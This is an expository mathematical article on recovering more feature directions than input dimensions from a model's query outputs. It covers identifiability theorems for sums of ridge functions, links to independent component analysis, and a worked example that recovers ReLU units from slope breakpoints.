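# Identifying and recovering more features than dimensions from a model's outputs

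## Features, superposition and query access

Feature recovery means finding the directions in input space that a function responds to, using only its outputs on chosen inputs. It belongs to computational learning theory, which studies what algorithms can learn and what resources they need. Interpretability researchers face this problem when they want to know which properties of an input a trained neural network detects. It also arises in security research on model extraction, in which an attacker rebuilds a network from its outputs on chosen inputs. In both fields, the hard case is a function that responds to more directions than its input has dimensions.

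The smallest interesting example has three directions in the plane. Take the unit vectors v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2), which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The function takes a point x, measures how far x extends along each vector (the dot product v·x), passes each of the three measurements through a curve of its own, and adds up the results:

f(x) = σ₁(v₁·x) + σ₂(v₂·x) + σ₃(v₃·x)

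An experimenter who sees only the function's outputs cannot see the three terms. They can query as many points as they like, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and get one number for each. Recovering the features from outputs alone means using these points and numbers to work out how many directions there are, where they point, and what each curve looks like.

Whether this is possible depends on the curves. If each one is the identity, σ(z) = z, then f is zero everywhere because the three vectors sum to zero, and no set of queries can reveal that it had any features. If each curve is instead the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(z, 0) that many neural networks use, then f(1, 0) = 1 and f(0, 1) ≈ 0.87, and the graph of f has creases along three lines through the origin, each perpendicular to one of the vectors. The creases reveal the vectors' directions, but only up to sign. Replacing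 all three vectors by their opposites leaves f unchanged, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z and the three projections sum to zero.

### A sum of ridge functions

The general version of this set-up comes from Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*. A ridge function is a function of many variables that depends on one projection only, σ(v·x). Over the plane its graph looks like a corrugated sheet: the height varies along v and stays level at right angles to it. The unit vector v is the feature direction, and the one-variable function σ, which turns the projection into a contribution to the output, is the response function. The model is a sum of n of these on a d-dimensional input:

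f(x) = σ₁(v₁·x) + … + σₙ(vₙ·x)

When n is larger than d, the set of directions is overcomplete. The response functions may all differ, and the experimenter need not know them beforehand. A neural network with one hidden layer fits the model. Each hidden neuron computes something like ±ReLU(w·x − b), and its response function σ can include the sign, the length of w and the offset b.

In a value query, the experimenter chooses an input x and reads the real number f(x). In practice the answers contain some error, if only because a trained model is only approximately a sum of ridge functions. Liu therefore assumes a noisy oracle, a function that differs from f by at most ε at every point. The error is otherwise unrestricted, so repeating a query and averaging the answers may not help.

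Recovery relies on three assumptions. First, each response satisfies σᵢ(0) = 0, which can be arranged by querying the origin and subtracting the answer from the others. Second, each response is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the change in its input. Otherwise it could rise and fall between two neighbouring queries without being detected. Third, the sine of the angle between any two directions is at least γ, because two features with almost the same direction and opposite responses would nearly cancel and be hard to detect. For the triangle, γ is √3/2, or about 0.87, which is well above zero. Even with these assumptions, finitely many queries cannot cover an infinite space, so an algorithm can guarantee some accuracy ε' only inside a ball of radius R.

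Features can be recovered one at a time if their directions are known and perpendicular. If the directions are the coordinate axes, for example, setting every coordinate but the first to zero and varying the first gives σ₁, because the other terms stay at σ(0) = 0. This fails for the triangle because the only point in the plane perpendicular to both v₂ and v₃ is the origin. Moving a distance t along v₁ returns σ₁(t) + σ₂(−t/2) + σ₃(−t/2), a mixture of all three features. More generally, when n exceeds d, at least one direction is a linear combination of the others. Any input perpendicular to the others is also perpendicular to that one, so its feature can't be isolated this way in any basis.

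### Where the overcomplete case comes from

The case n > d matters because of two claims about neural networks, both of which go back in their current form to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A layer of d neurons turns each input into a list of d numbers, its activation vector. The first claim, the linear representation hypothesis, is that networks represent features of the input as directions in the space of these vectors. If features 1 to n are present with strengths z₁ to zₙ, the activation vector is z₁a₁ + … + zₙaₙ, where aᵢ is the direction of feature i. The strengths can depend on the input in any complicated way; only the step from strengths to activations has to be linear. The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage and colleagues lean towards "a property to which a large enough network would reliably give a neuron of its own", and admit that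 this is slightly circular.

According to the superposition hypothesis, networks also represent more features than they have dimensions, using non-orthogonal directions. A d-dimensional space has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Because these directions overlap slightly, a reading along one also picks up a little of every other feature present. This interference is low when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time. Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon.

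*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the triangle of vectors to show what is lost when features share dimensions. If the three vectors stand for red, green and blue, a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point of the plane as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). Limiting every colour to at most two of the three primaries makes each point stand for one colour again, but it rules out salmon and white, which use all three.

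Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, originally motivated the superposition hypothesis, but they do not establish it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives a simple counterexample. If two features lie along perpendicular directions rotated 45° from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, yet rotating back separates the features completely. No rotation can separate three features in the plane this way, because there are only two axes.

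The evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version, on which networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak version, on which they represent some features that way. The strong version looks false, since transformer language models represent the days of the week on a circle, for instance. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because finding that one feature in one model isn't linear doesn't rule out linear features elsewhere. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

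Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a weighted sum of directions. Linear accessibility means that a dot product with a fixed probe vector bᵢ recovers the strength of feature i to within a small error. The two are not equivalent, although people often treat them as if they were. If at most k of n features are present at once, a suitable nonlinear method can recover their strengths from a layer whose width is of the order of k·log(n/k), but a linear readout needs a width that grows almost with the square of k. A feature can therefore have two different vectors, one along which the network writes it and one along which something later reads it. In a sum of ridge functions, vᵢ is the reading vector, because it appears only inside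 the dot product vᵢ·x.

### Determined by the function, and findable in practice

Features are identifiable if the values of f determine their directions and responses, however much computation it takes to work them out. Some ambiguity is always present and harmless, because the order of the terms in a sum is arbitrary and replacing vᵢ by −vᵢ while mirroring σᵢ changes nothing. Any further ambiguity, as with the identity responses in the triangle, means the features are not identifiable. Features are efficiently recoverable if some algorithm finds them with a number of queries and a running time that grow only polynomially in n, d, L, R, 1/γ and 1/ε'. Liu shows that, under the assumptions above, even overcomplete features are identifiable as long as their responses are nonlinear. Showing that they are efficiently recoverable takes much more work.

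*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives a one-dimensional example of a feature that is determined by the function but hard to find with queries. Three ReLU neurons can combine into a function that is zero everywhere except for a small bump on an interval of width δ. An experimenter who does not know where the bump is needs on the order of 1/δ queries to get one nonzero output, and δ can be arbitrarily small. Binary search does not help, because the slope is zero at both ends of the search range and in the middle, which gives no indication of which half contains the bump.

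Recovering a network takes computation as well as queries. Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022), in *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*, study networks with one hidden layer, random weights and smooth responses. They prove that of the order of d·n²·log²n queries are enough to recover every weight and offset, for n up to nearly the order of d². Their bound on the total computation, however, is polynomial only while n stays proportional to d. For larger n, the method has to distinguish the right peaks of a certain function on the sphere from the wrong ones, and they have no proof that this is quick. It was quick in their experiments, which went up to about d²/2 neurons, so the missing guarantee may reflect the limits of the proof more than the difficulty of the problem.

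### Querying a function, or observing a layer

The kind of access matters as much as the kind of function. With value queries, the experimenter picks any vector x, however unnatural, and reads f(x). The other common kind of access is a sample of activations. The experimenter runs a network on ordinary text or images, records the vectors that appear in one layer, and looks for a set of directions that would explain them as sparse sums. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn such a set by rebuilding each activation from a few of the directions. The experimenter doesn't choose the activation vectors, and the calculation uses no outputs. This approach estimates the writing directions aᵢ, while queries to f aim to recover the reading directions vᵢ.

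Recovering directions is also a different task from recovering strengths. The clash between dark red and salmon occurs even when all three directions are known, because the strengths can't be recovered from a single point. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two tasks when grading claims about features, and note that success at one does not guarantee success at the other. For example, a decoder may read the strengths accurately while the directions that generated the data remain ambiguous.

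Here, "black box" means that the experimenter cannot see the weights or the separate terms of f. Liu still requires that the model be close to a sum of features in a known representation space, and that the experimenter be able to put any vector from that space into the function. This is no restriction for a small network that takes raw numbers as input. Users of a language model behind a text interface, however, can send words but cannot place an arbitrary vector in one of its middle layers. Someone who holds the weights can do that by treating the chosen layer as the input and everything after it as f, but they have more access than an attacker who has only the interface.

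Three families of algorithm recover directions from value queries. For ReLU networks, Chen and colleagues follow f along a straight line and look for the points where its slope changes, each of which marks a neuron switching on or off. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) uses the same approach. For smooth responses, Fornasier and colleagues estimate the matrix of second derivatives of f at many points. This matrix is always a weighted sum of the matrices vᵢvᵢᵀ, so they search the span of the estimates for matrices of the form vvᵀ. Liu uses the Fourier transform, which for a single ridge function is zero except on the line through the origin along v, and searches the space of frequencies for the n lines on which the transform of f is concentrated.

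## When the features are uniquely determined

A function f may have more than one decomposition into ridge functions, even when its value is known at every point. Some differences between decompositions are trivial, such as the order of the terms and the signs of the vectors. A constant can also move between responses, since adding 5 to σ₁ and subtracting 5 from σ₂ leaves the sum unchanged. Liu's condition σᵢ(0) = 0 prevents this, and requiring every vᵢ to have length one prevents rescaling a vector and adjusting its response to compensate. Two terms along the same line count as one feature, because σ₁(v·x) + σ₂(v·x) is a single ridge function with response σ₁ + σ₂.

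None of this affects which directions appear. More seriously, for some responses the second person's list can contain directions that are missing from the first.

### Linear and quadratic responses

If every response is linear, σᵢ(z) = cᵢz, the sum collapses:

f(x) = (c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ)·x

The outputs determine the vector in the bracket but nothing else about the vectors that went into it, so no query can distinguish a hundred linear features from a single one.

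Overcomplete sets have a milder form of this problem even when their responses are nonlinear. When n exceeds d, some weighted sum λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ equals zero without all the weights being zero. Adding λᵢz to each σᵢ then adds nothing to f. In the triangle the three vectors sum to zero, so one can add the same multiple of z to all three responses. Subtracting z/2 from a ReLU gives |z|/2, and therefore

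ReLU(v₁·x) + ReLU(v₂·x) + ReLU(v₃·x) = ½(|v₁·x| + |v₂·x| + |v₃·x|)

at every point of the plane. The values of f fix the three lines in this example, but not which way along each line the feature points.

Quadratic responses cause a worse failure. Take three unit vectors in the plane at 120° to each other, each with response σ(z) = z². If x has length ‖x‖ and makes an angle φ with v₁, its projections are ‖x‖ times cos φ, cos(φ − 120°) and cos(φ + 120°). Since cos²φ = ½(1 + cos 2φ), the three squares add up to 3/2 plus half the sum of three cosines whose angles are again 120° apart. Those cosines cancel, which leaves

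(v₁·x)² + (v₂·x)² + (v₃·x)² = 1.5‖x‖²

The right-hand side does not contain φ, so rotating the three vectors together by any angle leaves f unchanged. Even someone who knew every value of f could not tell which way the vectors point.

Quadratic responses can leave the features undetermined even when there are no more features than dimensions. In two dimensions, for example, the squared responses of any two perpendicular unit vectors sum to ‖x‖² by Pythagoras, so the sum doesn't identify the pair. In d dimensions, a sum of terms cᵢ(vᵢ·x)² equals xᵀMx, where M = c₁v₁v₁ᵀ + … + cₙvₙvₙᵀ. The function depends only on the d(d+1)/2 independent entries of M, and many different sets of directions produce the same M.

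### When a sum of ridge functions vanishes

Only polynomial responses can cause failures like these. To prove this, suppose σ₁(v₁·x) + … + σₙ(vₙ·x) and τ₁(w₁·x) + … + τₘ(wₘ·x) are the same function. Subtracting one sum from the other and merging terms with parallel directions gives a sum of ridge functions in pairwise non-parallel directions that equals zero everywhere. It is therefore enough to know which sums of this kind can equal zero everywhere.

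Buhmann and Pinkus (1999), in *Identifying Linear Combinations of Ridge Functions*, give the answer. Let v₁, …, vᵣ be pairwise non-parallel, let g₁, …, gᵣ be continuous, and suppose that

g₁(v₁·x) + … + gᵣ(vᵣ·x) = 0 for every x.

Then each gᵢ is a polynomial of degree at most r − 2. This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions d, so r can exceed d by any amount.

The proof eliminates the terms one at a time. To eliminate g₂, we choose a vector c₂ that is perpendicular to v₂ but not to v₁. Such a vector exists because v₁ and v₂ are not parallel; one example is v₁ minus its projection onto v₂. We then subtract the sum at x from the sum at x + c₂. The shift leaves v₂·x unchanged, so g₂ cancels. Every other term remains a ridge function in its old direction, with gᵢ(z) replaced by gᵢ(z + c₂·vᵢ) − gᵢ(z).

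We repeat this with a shift c₃ perpendicular to v₃, a shift c₄ perpendicular to v₄, and so on up to cᵣ. After r − 1 rounds, only the repeated difference of g₁ remains, and it is zero because the original sum was zero. The steps in this difference are hⱼ = cⱼ·v₁. None of them is zero, so we can make them any size by rescaling the shifts. Every (r − 1)-fold difference of g₁ is therefore zero, for any step sizes and any starting point.

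If g₁ is smooth, dividing its differences by the product of the steps and letting the steps shrink to zero shows that its derivative of order r − 1 is zero everywhere, so g₁ is a polynomial of degree at most r − 2. If g₁ is only continuous, averaging it over a short interval with a smooth bump as the weight gives a smooth function whose differences also vanish. This function is therefore a polynomial of degree at most r − 2. As the bump narrows, these polynomials converge to g₁ on every bounded interval. A limit of polynomials of degree at most r − 2 is also such a polynomial, so g₁ is one too. The same argument applies to the other responses.

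When r = 3, the theorem allows only polynomials of degree one, as in the triangle with identity responses. When r = 4, it allows quadratics, as in the two perpendicular pairs, where the sum of the squares along one pair minus the sum along the other is zero.

Pinkus (2012) shows in *Smoothness and uniqueness in ridge function representation* that no smaller bound holds for all directions. In the plane, the polynomials whose terms all have degree k form a space of dimension k + 1, so the k-th powers of any k + 2 projections satisfy a linear relation. Taking k = r − 2 gives a vanishing sum that contains terms of degree r − 2. The bound drops when the directions are spread through more dimensions. If any d of them are linearly independent, a single shift can be perpendicular to d − 1 of them, which eliminates d − 1 terms in one round, so the degree is at most (r − 2)/(d − 1), rounded down. This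 lower bound is only limited help against ambiguity, because a rival decomposition can use any directions, so the quadratic failure persists in every dimension.

Pinkus also gives an exact test for whether a polynomial feature of degree k along a new direction a is a combination of features along old directions. It is one if and only if every polynomial whose terms all have degree k, and which is zero at all the old directions, is also zero at a. For example, suppose the old features are squares along the two axes of the plane. The polynomial x₁x₂ is zero on both axes and nowhere else, so no square along a slanted direction is a combination of those two squares. If we add a square along a third direction, only the zero polynomial is zero at all three directions, so a square along any fourth direction is a combination of the three squares.

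### Isolating a response with four queries

The same shifts work on an f that is not zero. They offer a way round the difficulty that, in the triangle, no line through the plane isolates one feature. For v₁, take a shift along the line perpendicular to v₂ and another along the line perpendicular to v₃, sized so that the first moves v₁·x by p and the second moves it by q. Query the four corners of the parallelogram that the two shifts make with the origin, and combine the answers with alternating signs. The responses σ₂ and σ₃ cancel in pairs, and with σ₁(0) = 0 what remains is

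σ₁(p + q) − σ₁(p) − σ₁(q)

For the ReLU triangle with p = 1 and q = −1, the corners are (0, 0), (1, 0.58), (−1, 0.58) and (0, 1.15), where f equals 0, 1, 1 and 1. The combination is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. It would be zero if σ₁ were linear, so these four values are enough to show that f responds nonlinearly along v₁.

Buhmann and Pinkus turn this into a method for finding all the responses, up to polynomials of degree n − 2, when the directions are known. They describe it as more theoretical than practical, and the number of queries can indeed be impractical, because it doubles with each extra shift. Fifty features in a plane need 49 shifts, or more than 500 trillion queries, and the method sums the outputs, so their errors add up too. Fifty features in ten dimensions need only six shifts and 64 queries if every set of ten directions is linearly independent, though one of those shifts may be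 so close to perpendicular to v₁ that it has to be very long. The method also assumes that the directions are known, whereas the experimenter has to find them.

### How well behaved the responses must be

The theorem fails for completely arbitrary functions. Setting the four-corner combination to zero gives g(p + q) = g(p) + g(q), known as Cauchy's functional equation. The obvious solutions are g(z) = cz. There are others, built from a basis of the real numbers over the rational ones, and for any such h the three terms in

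h(x₁) + h(x₂) − h(x₁ + x₂) = 0

are ridge functions in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) that sum to zero without being polynomials. Ismailov (2020), in *Notes on Ridge Functions and Neural Networks*, calls these solutions wild: they are continuous nowhere, monotone on no interval and unbounded on every set of positive measure. He also explains when they can interfere. If the directions are linearly independent, some line through the origin is perpendicular to all but one of them, and f along that line shows the remaining response directly. If λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ = 0 with some weight nonzero, the functions h(λᵢz) sum to zero. So every overcomplete set admits a wild example.

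Very weak conditions on the responses exclude nonlinear solutions of Cauchy's equation. Buhmann and Pinkus prove the theorem for continuous responses and extend it to responses that are only integrable on bounded intervals. Pinkus weakens the condition further, requiring only that whenever a response differs from a continuous function by a solution of Cauchy's equation, that solution is linear. This holds for every Lebesgue measurable function, including any function that a neural network computes, and for any function that is continuous at even one point.

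Pinkus's condition also guarantees that each response has at least as many continuous derivatives as f. Corners in one response can't cancel corners in another, because they lie along different families of lines, so any corner in a response is visible somewhere in f. If the responses are arbitrary, a smooth f need not have smooth terms, but *A representation problem for smooth sums of ridge functions* (2020) proves that one can replace the k rough terms with k smooth ones in the same directions, plus a polynomial of degree at most k − 1.

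For the experimenter's problem, then, regularity in this sense is cheap. The polynomials are what remains to be excluded.

### What the Lipschitz condition excludes

An L-Lipschitz function grows no faster than a straight line of slope L. A polynomial of degree two or more eventually outgrows every straight line, so only polynomials of degree at most one are Lipschitz on the whole real line.

Suppose f has two decompositions, each with finitely many Lipschitz responses, and v₁, a direction in the first, lies along none of the directions in the second. Subtracting one decomposition from the other leaves σ₁ as the only response in its direction, so σ₁ is a polynomial by the theorem, and it is linear because it is also Lipschitz. If σ₁ is nonlinear, its direction must therefore appear in every such decomposition of f. When the second decomposition does have a term along the same line, the difference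 between the two responses is again a Lipschitz polynomial, so the responses agree up to a linear term. This holds for any finite number of features in two or more dimensions.

The remaining freedom is in the linear terms, as when ReLU(z) became |z|/2. These terms can move between responses as long as their vectors add up to the same total, and directions with purely linear responses can be added or removed. The nonlinear part of f always comes from the same list of lines.

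Liu's "takeaway" is also that individual features are identifiable even in superposition, "as long as the response functions are nonlinear". This is true under the Lipschitz assumption but not in general, because z² is nonlinear and with z² responses the rotated trios are indistinguishable. Liu justifies the assumption in terms of rapid changes between neighbouring queries, but identifiability depends on slow growth far from the origin. Without a limit on growth, the correct condition would be that the responses are not polynomials.

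Identifiability itself could therefore have been proved in 1999, since Liu's statement follows from Buhmann and Pinkus's theorem in a few lines. The advance in Liu's paper is an algorithm that finds the features in polynomial time from inexact answers. The older theorem still matters for the superposition debate because it shows that whether the features are uniquely determined depends little on n. A thousand Lipschitz features in two dimensions are as well determined as two, provided their responses are nonlinear and the experimenter has perfect access to f.

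For most of the paper, Liu also assumes that |σᵢ(z)| ≤ 1 everywhere, and removes this assumption at the end. A bounded polynomial is constant, and since σᵢ(0) = 0, the constant is zero. So in the bounded case f determines every response completely, and it determines every direction except those whose responses are identically zero. This is why "degenerate" means constant in that part of the argument and linear in the final result.

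Earlier uniqueness theorems for neural networks also relied on bounded responses. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that the outputs of a one-hidden-layer network with the S-shaped activation tanh determine all its weights, up to the order of the neurons and matching changes of sign, if no neuron is redundant. Charles Fefferman later proved a similar result for tanh networks with many layers, under conditions that hold for typical weights. These theorems determine more than the general one because the activation is known in advance. Buhmann and Pinkus note that non-parallel directions are an unnatural requirement for a network, because two neurons may have parallel weights and different offsets. Their theorem treats all such neurons as one ridge function. Separating them is a further problem in one variable, which is to find when a weighted sum of shifted and stretched copies of the activation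 can be a polynomial. Any of Liu's features may likewise combine several neurons.

### Queries outside the ball

The argument from slow growth depends on what happens far from the origin, and a finite experiment covers only a bounded region. The following response shows that the difference matters. Fix a radius R and set

σ(z) = z² for |z| ≤ R, and σ(z) = 2R|z| − R² for |z| > R.

This is a parabola that continues along its tangent lines beyond R. Its slope stays between −2R and 2R, so it is Lipschitz, and it is not linear. By the previous argument, f determines the directions of three such features at 120°. But if ‖x‖ ≤ R, each projection vᵢ·x lies between −R and R, where σ is the square. Inside the ball, f therefore equals 1.5‖x‖², and rotating the three directions together does not change its values. An experimenter who queries only inside the ball cannot find the directions, even with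 unlimited exact answers.

Outside the ball, different trios give different functions. At the point (2R, 0), the trio with v₁ = (1, 0) has projections 2R, −R and −R. The responses are 3R², R² and R², so f = 5R². Rotating the trio by 30° changes the projections to about 1.73R, −1.73R and 0, and f becomes about 4.93R². The two functions therefore differ by just over one per cent at this point, which is twice the ball's radius from the origin.

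If σ(z) = az² near the origin and its slope may not exceed L, it can stay quadratic out to |z| = L/(2a), which is farther for a shallower parabola. With L = 1 and a = 0.02, the response deviates from the best straight line by up to 0.01 on the interval from −1 to 1, yet all trios of such features give the same output out to distance 25. More generally, a response that deviates from a straight line by up to ε′ on [−R, R] can stay quadratic out to a distance of LR²/(4ε′). Any method guaranteed to find the directions of all responses that nonlinear must be able to query at least that far out.

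Liu's guarantee is consistent with this. The algorithm recovers an accurate copy of f inside the ball of radius R, and the directions of responses that are nonlinear enough there. But it may query the oracle anywhere, so the oracle's error must be at most ε everywhere, not just inside the ball. This is a demanding condition for a trained model, because training doesn't control how the model behaves on inputs many times larger than any in its training data.

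Nearby queries are enough to determine the direction of some responses. The shifts in the proof can be arbitrarily short, so a version of the theorem holds inside a ball of radius R. If a sum of ridge functions is zero throughout the ball, each response is a polynomial on the corresponding interval. Exact queries within the ball therefore determine the direction of any response that is not a polynomial on [−R, R]. ReLU is one example, because no polynomial has a corner at zero. The difficult responses match a polynomial over the whole region of interest and depart from it only outside.

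### Nearly parallel directions

The exact theorem requires that no two directions be parallel, and a difference of a millionth of a degree is enough. With errors in the answers it is not. Let v and v′ be unit vectors whose angle has sine γ, and give them opposite responses:

f(x) = σ(v·x) − σ(v′·x)

For small γ, the two projections of a point in the ball of radius R differ by at most about γR, so the two terms differ by at most about LγR. If that is less than ε, an oracle that answers zero throughout the ball stays within its permitted error. With L = 1, R = 10 and ε = 0.001, the angle must be below about 0.006 degrees. The answers may then contain no trace of either feature, even if both are strong and strongly nonlinear.

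If the two responses have the same sign, an experimenter limited to inputs in the ball may count one feature instead of two. For those inputs, the sum σ(v·x) + σ(v′·x) is within LγR of 2σ(u·x), where u is the unit vector halfway between v and v′.

The experimenter can separate them again by going further from the origin. To see σ(z) alone, the experimenter needs a point where v·x = z and v′·x = 0. The nearest one is at distance z/γ from the origin, so halving γ doubles the distance. The same factor occurs in the proof of the theorem, where a shift of length one perpendicular to v′ changes v·x by the sine of the angle. This is why Liu assumes a separation of at least γ and why 1/γ is among the quantities that determine the resources the algorithm needs.

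Finding the individual directions requires separation, but Liu remarks that reproducing f may not. The cancelling pair shows why, since the zero function is already an accurate copy of f inside the ball.

### The same theorem in independent component analysis

Statisticians have studied this uniqueness problem in a setting with no function to query. Independent component analysis starts from recordings that mix several independent signals, such as those from two microphones in a room with three speakers. The model is x = As, where s lists the J unknown sources, x lists the I observations, and column aⱼ of the matrix A gives how strongly source j reaches each microphone. The aim is to recover the columns of A from the distribution of x. The model is overcomplete when J exceeds I.

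A sum of ridge functions appears as soon as one takes the characteristic function of x, the average of exp(i u·x) over the distribution, where i is the imaginary unit and u is any vector of length I that the analyst cares to choose. Since u·x = (a₁·u)s₁ + … + (a_J·u)s_J and the sources are independent, this average is a product with one factor per source. Its logarithm, which exists near u = 0, is therefore a sum:

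Ψₓ(u) = Ψ₁(a₁·u) + … + Ψ_J(a_J·u)

Here Ψⱼ is the log-characteristic function of source j. The columns of A correspond to the feature directions, and the functions Ψⱼ to the responses.

For a standard Gaussian source, Ψ(t) = −t²/2, so Gaussian sources correspond to the quadratic features and are ambiguous in the same way. Two independent standard Gaussians along perpendicular axes have a joint distribution that is unchanged by rotation, so the distribution doesn't determine the axes. This is the statistical version of the identity for perpendicular pairs. Marcinkiewicz's theorem rules out polynomials of higher degree, because a log-characteristic function that is a polynomial has degree at most two. Lipschitzness plays the same role for queries, but it limits polynomials to degree one and so excludes quadratics as well.

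*Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models* (Eriksson and Koivunen, 2004) extended Pierre Comon's earlier conditions to a wider class of mixing models and source distributions. According to Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, the 2004 paper showed for the overcomplete case that, when no source is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines the columns up to order and scale if and only if no two of them are parallel. This is the counterpart of the statement for nonlinear Lipschitz responses. Knowing the columns is not enough to recover the sources, because a matrix with more columns than rows has no inverse to undo the mixing.

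With two or more Gaussian sources the columns are never determined. Wang and Seigal settle the case in between, a single Gaussian source. One might expect a single quadratic to be harmless, because it has no partner to rotate with. But the other sources may contain Gaussian noise of their own, and moving that noise around can change the direction of the Gaussian source. Consider three sources that reach two microphones along the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with the Gaussian one along (1, 1). The identity

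(u₁ + 2u₂)² = −u₁² + 2u₂² + 2(u₁ + u₂)²

expresses a square along the new direction (1, 2) through squares along the three old ones. Wang and Seigal use it to construct two sets of independent sources with the same distribution at the microphones, one with its Gaussian source along (1, 1) and the other with it along (1, 2). The non-Gaussian sources absorb the difference by gaining or losing Gaussian noise.

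By their general criterion, the columns are determined for every choice of non-Gaussian sources alongside the Gaussian one exactly when no weighted sum of the matrices a₁a₁ᵀ, …, a_Ja_Jᵀ has the form bbᵀ with b not parallel to any of a₁, …, a_J. For typical mixing matrices, whether this holds depends almost entirely on I and J. The columns are determined when J is at most I(I − 1)/2 and are not when J exceeds that number by two or more. With ten microphones, the columns of a typical mixture are determined for up to 45 sources but not for 47 or more. Sums of Lipschitz ridge functions have no such limit on n, because the Lipschitz condition leaves no quadratic part to exchange.

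## Recovering ReLU features from the points where the slope changes

Because corners along different directions cannot cancel, an experimenter can find the feature directions of a ReLU network from the corners in f. Take a network with one hidden layer of n units:

f(x) = s₁ReLU(w₁·x − b₁) + … + sₙReLU(wₙ·x − bₙ)

Each sign sᵢ is +1 or −1, the weight vector wᵢ lies along the feature direction vᵢ, and the offset bᵢ sets the point where the unit switches on. The coefficient sᵢ only needs to be a sign because any positive factor can be absorbed into wᵢ and bᵢ, as in 2ReLU(z) = ReLU(2z).

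Unit i is active where wᵢ·x > bᵢ and contributes nothing elsewhere. Its boundary, where wᵢ·x = bᵢ, is a hyperplane perpendicular to wᵢ (a line if the input is two-dimensional). The boundaries divide the input space into regions. Within a region, the same units stay active, so f is linear plus a constant, and its gradient is the sum of sᵢwᵢ over those units. Crossing boundary i adds or removes one term, so the gradient changes by wᵢ or −wᵢ.

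A straight line through the input space crosses each boundary exactly once, unless the two are parallel. Along the line, f is piecewise linear, with one breakpoint for each unit.

### Three units in the plane

Consider three units in two dimensions:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + 2ReLU(x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)

The experimenter queries f along the line x = (t, 0.5t + 0.2). The first unit switches on at t = 0, the second at t = 1.6 and the third at t = 2.8/1.5, or about 1.87. The slope of f along the line starts at 0 and changes to 1, then 2, then 0.5 at these points.

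The experimenter, who sees none of this, finds the breakpoints by bisection, using two nearby queries to measure the slope at any point on the line. The search begins with the segment from t = −4 to t = 5. The slope is 0 at the left end and 1 at the midpoint, t = 0.5, so the left half contains a breakpoint. The experimenter keeps that half, measures the slope at its midpoint, and repeats, keeping the left half if the slopes at its ends differ and the right half otherwise. After six halvings the interval is 0.14 long, shorter than the smallest gap between breakpoints, so it contains only one. The straight pieces on either side have the formulas 0 and t, so the breakpoint is exactly where they meet, at t = 0. The search then starts again just to the right of it.

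Next, we measure the gradient on each side of each breakpoint. For the third breakpoint, we use the points at t = 1.7 and t = 2, which are (1.7, 1.05) and (2, 1.2). At the first point f = 1.8. Raising x₁ by 0.02 gives 1.82 and raising x₂ by 0.02 gives 1.84, so the gradient is (1, 2). At the second point f = 2.2, and the same two steps give 2.2 and 2.22, so the gradient is (0, 1). These gradients are exact because f is linear within each region and the steps are too short to leave it. In d dimensions, measuring a gradient this way takes d + 1 queries.

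The jump is (0, 1) − (1, 2) = −(1, 1), so the third unit's direction is (1, 1) scaled to length one. The full formulas on the two sides are x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 and x₂ + 1. Their difference, −(x₁ + x₂ − 3), gives the offset and is zero exactly on the boundary. The other two breakpoints give jumps of (1, 0) and (0, 2).

A search along the x₁-axis would have found only two units, because that axis runs parallel to the second unit's boundary and never crosses it. With probability one, a line in a random direction is not parallel to any of the boundaries, so it crosses them all.

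### The active side and the linear remainder

A jump in the gradient determines the boundary but not which side of it is active. When the gradient changes by −(1, 1), either −ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3) has switched on or −ReLU(3 − x₁ − x₂) has switched off. The sign sᵢ can be found from the slope along the line, which increases at the boundary if sᵢ = +1 and decreases if sᵢ = −1, whichever side is active.

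An experimenter who guesses the active sides wrongly makes an error of a very simple kind. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, turning a unit round changes f only by a linear function and a constant. Suppose the experimenter gets all three units of the example the wrong way round. Subtracting the guessed units from f leaves x₂ + 1 at every point of the plane, and so

f(x) = ReLU(−x₁) + 2ReLU(1 − x₂) − ReLU(3 − x₁ − x₂) + x₂ + 1

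This is the same function as before, with the same three boundaries. One gradient and one value, measured anywhere away from a boundary, are enough to find the remainder x₂ + 1.

Daniely and Granot stop at this point and return the units together with the linear remainder. This still recovers the features as fully as f determines them, because the uniqueness theorem also lets linear terms move between responses. Someone who wants the original network, and knows that it had no separate linear term, must find which units to turn round to make the remainder disappear. In the example, only one of the eight combinations works. With n units there are 2ⁿ combinations, and in the triangle of ReLUs from the first section, two of them give the same function, so no further query could distinguish them.

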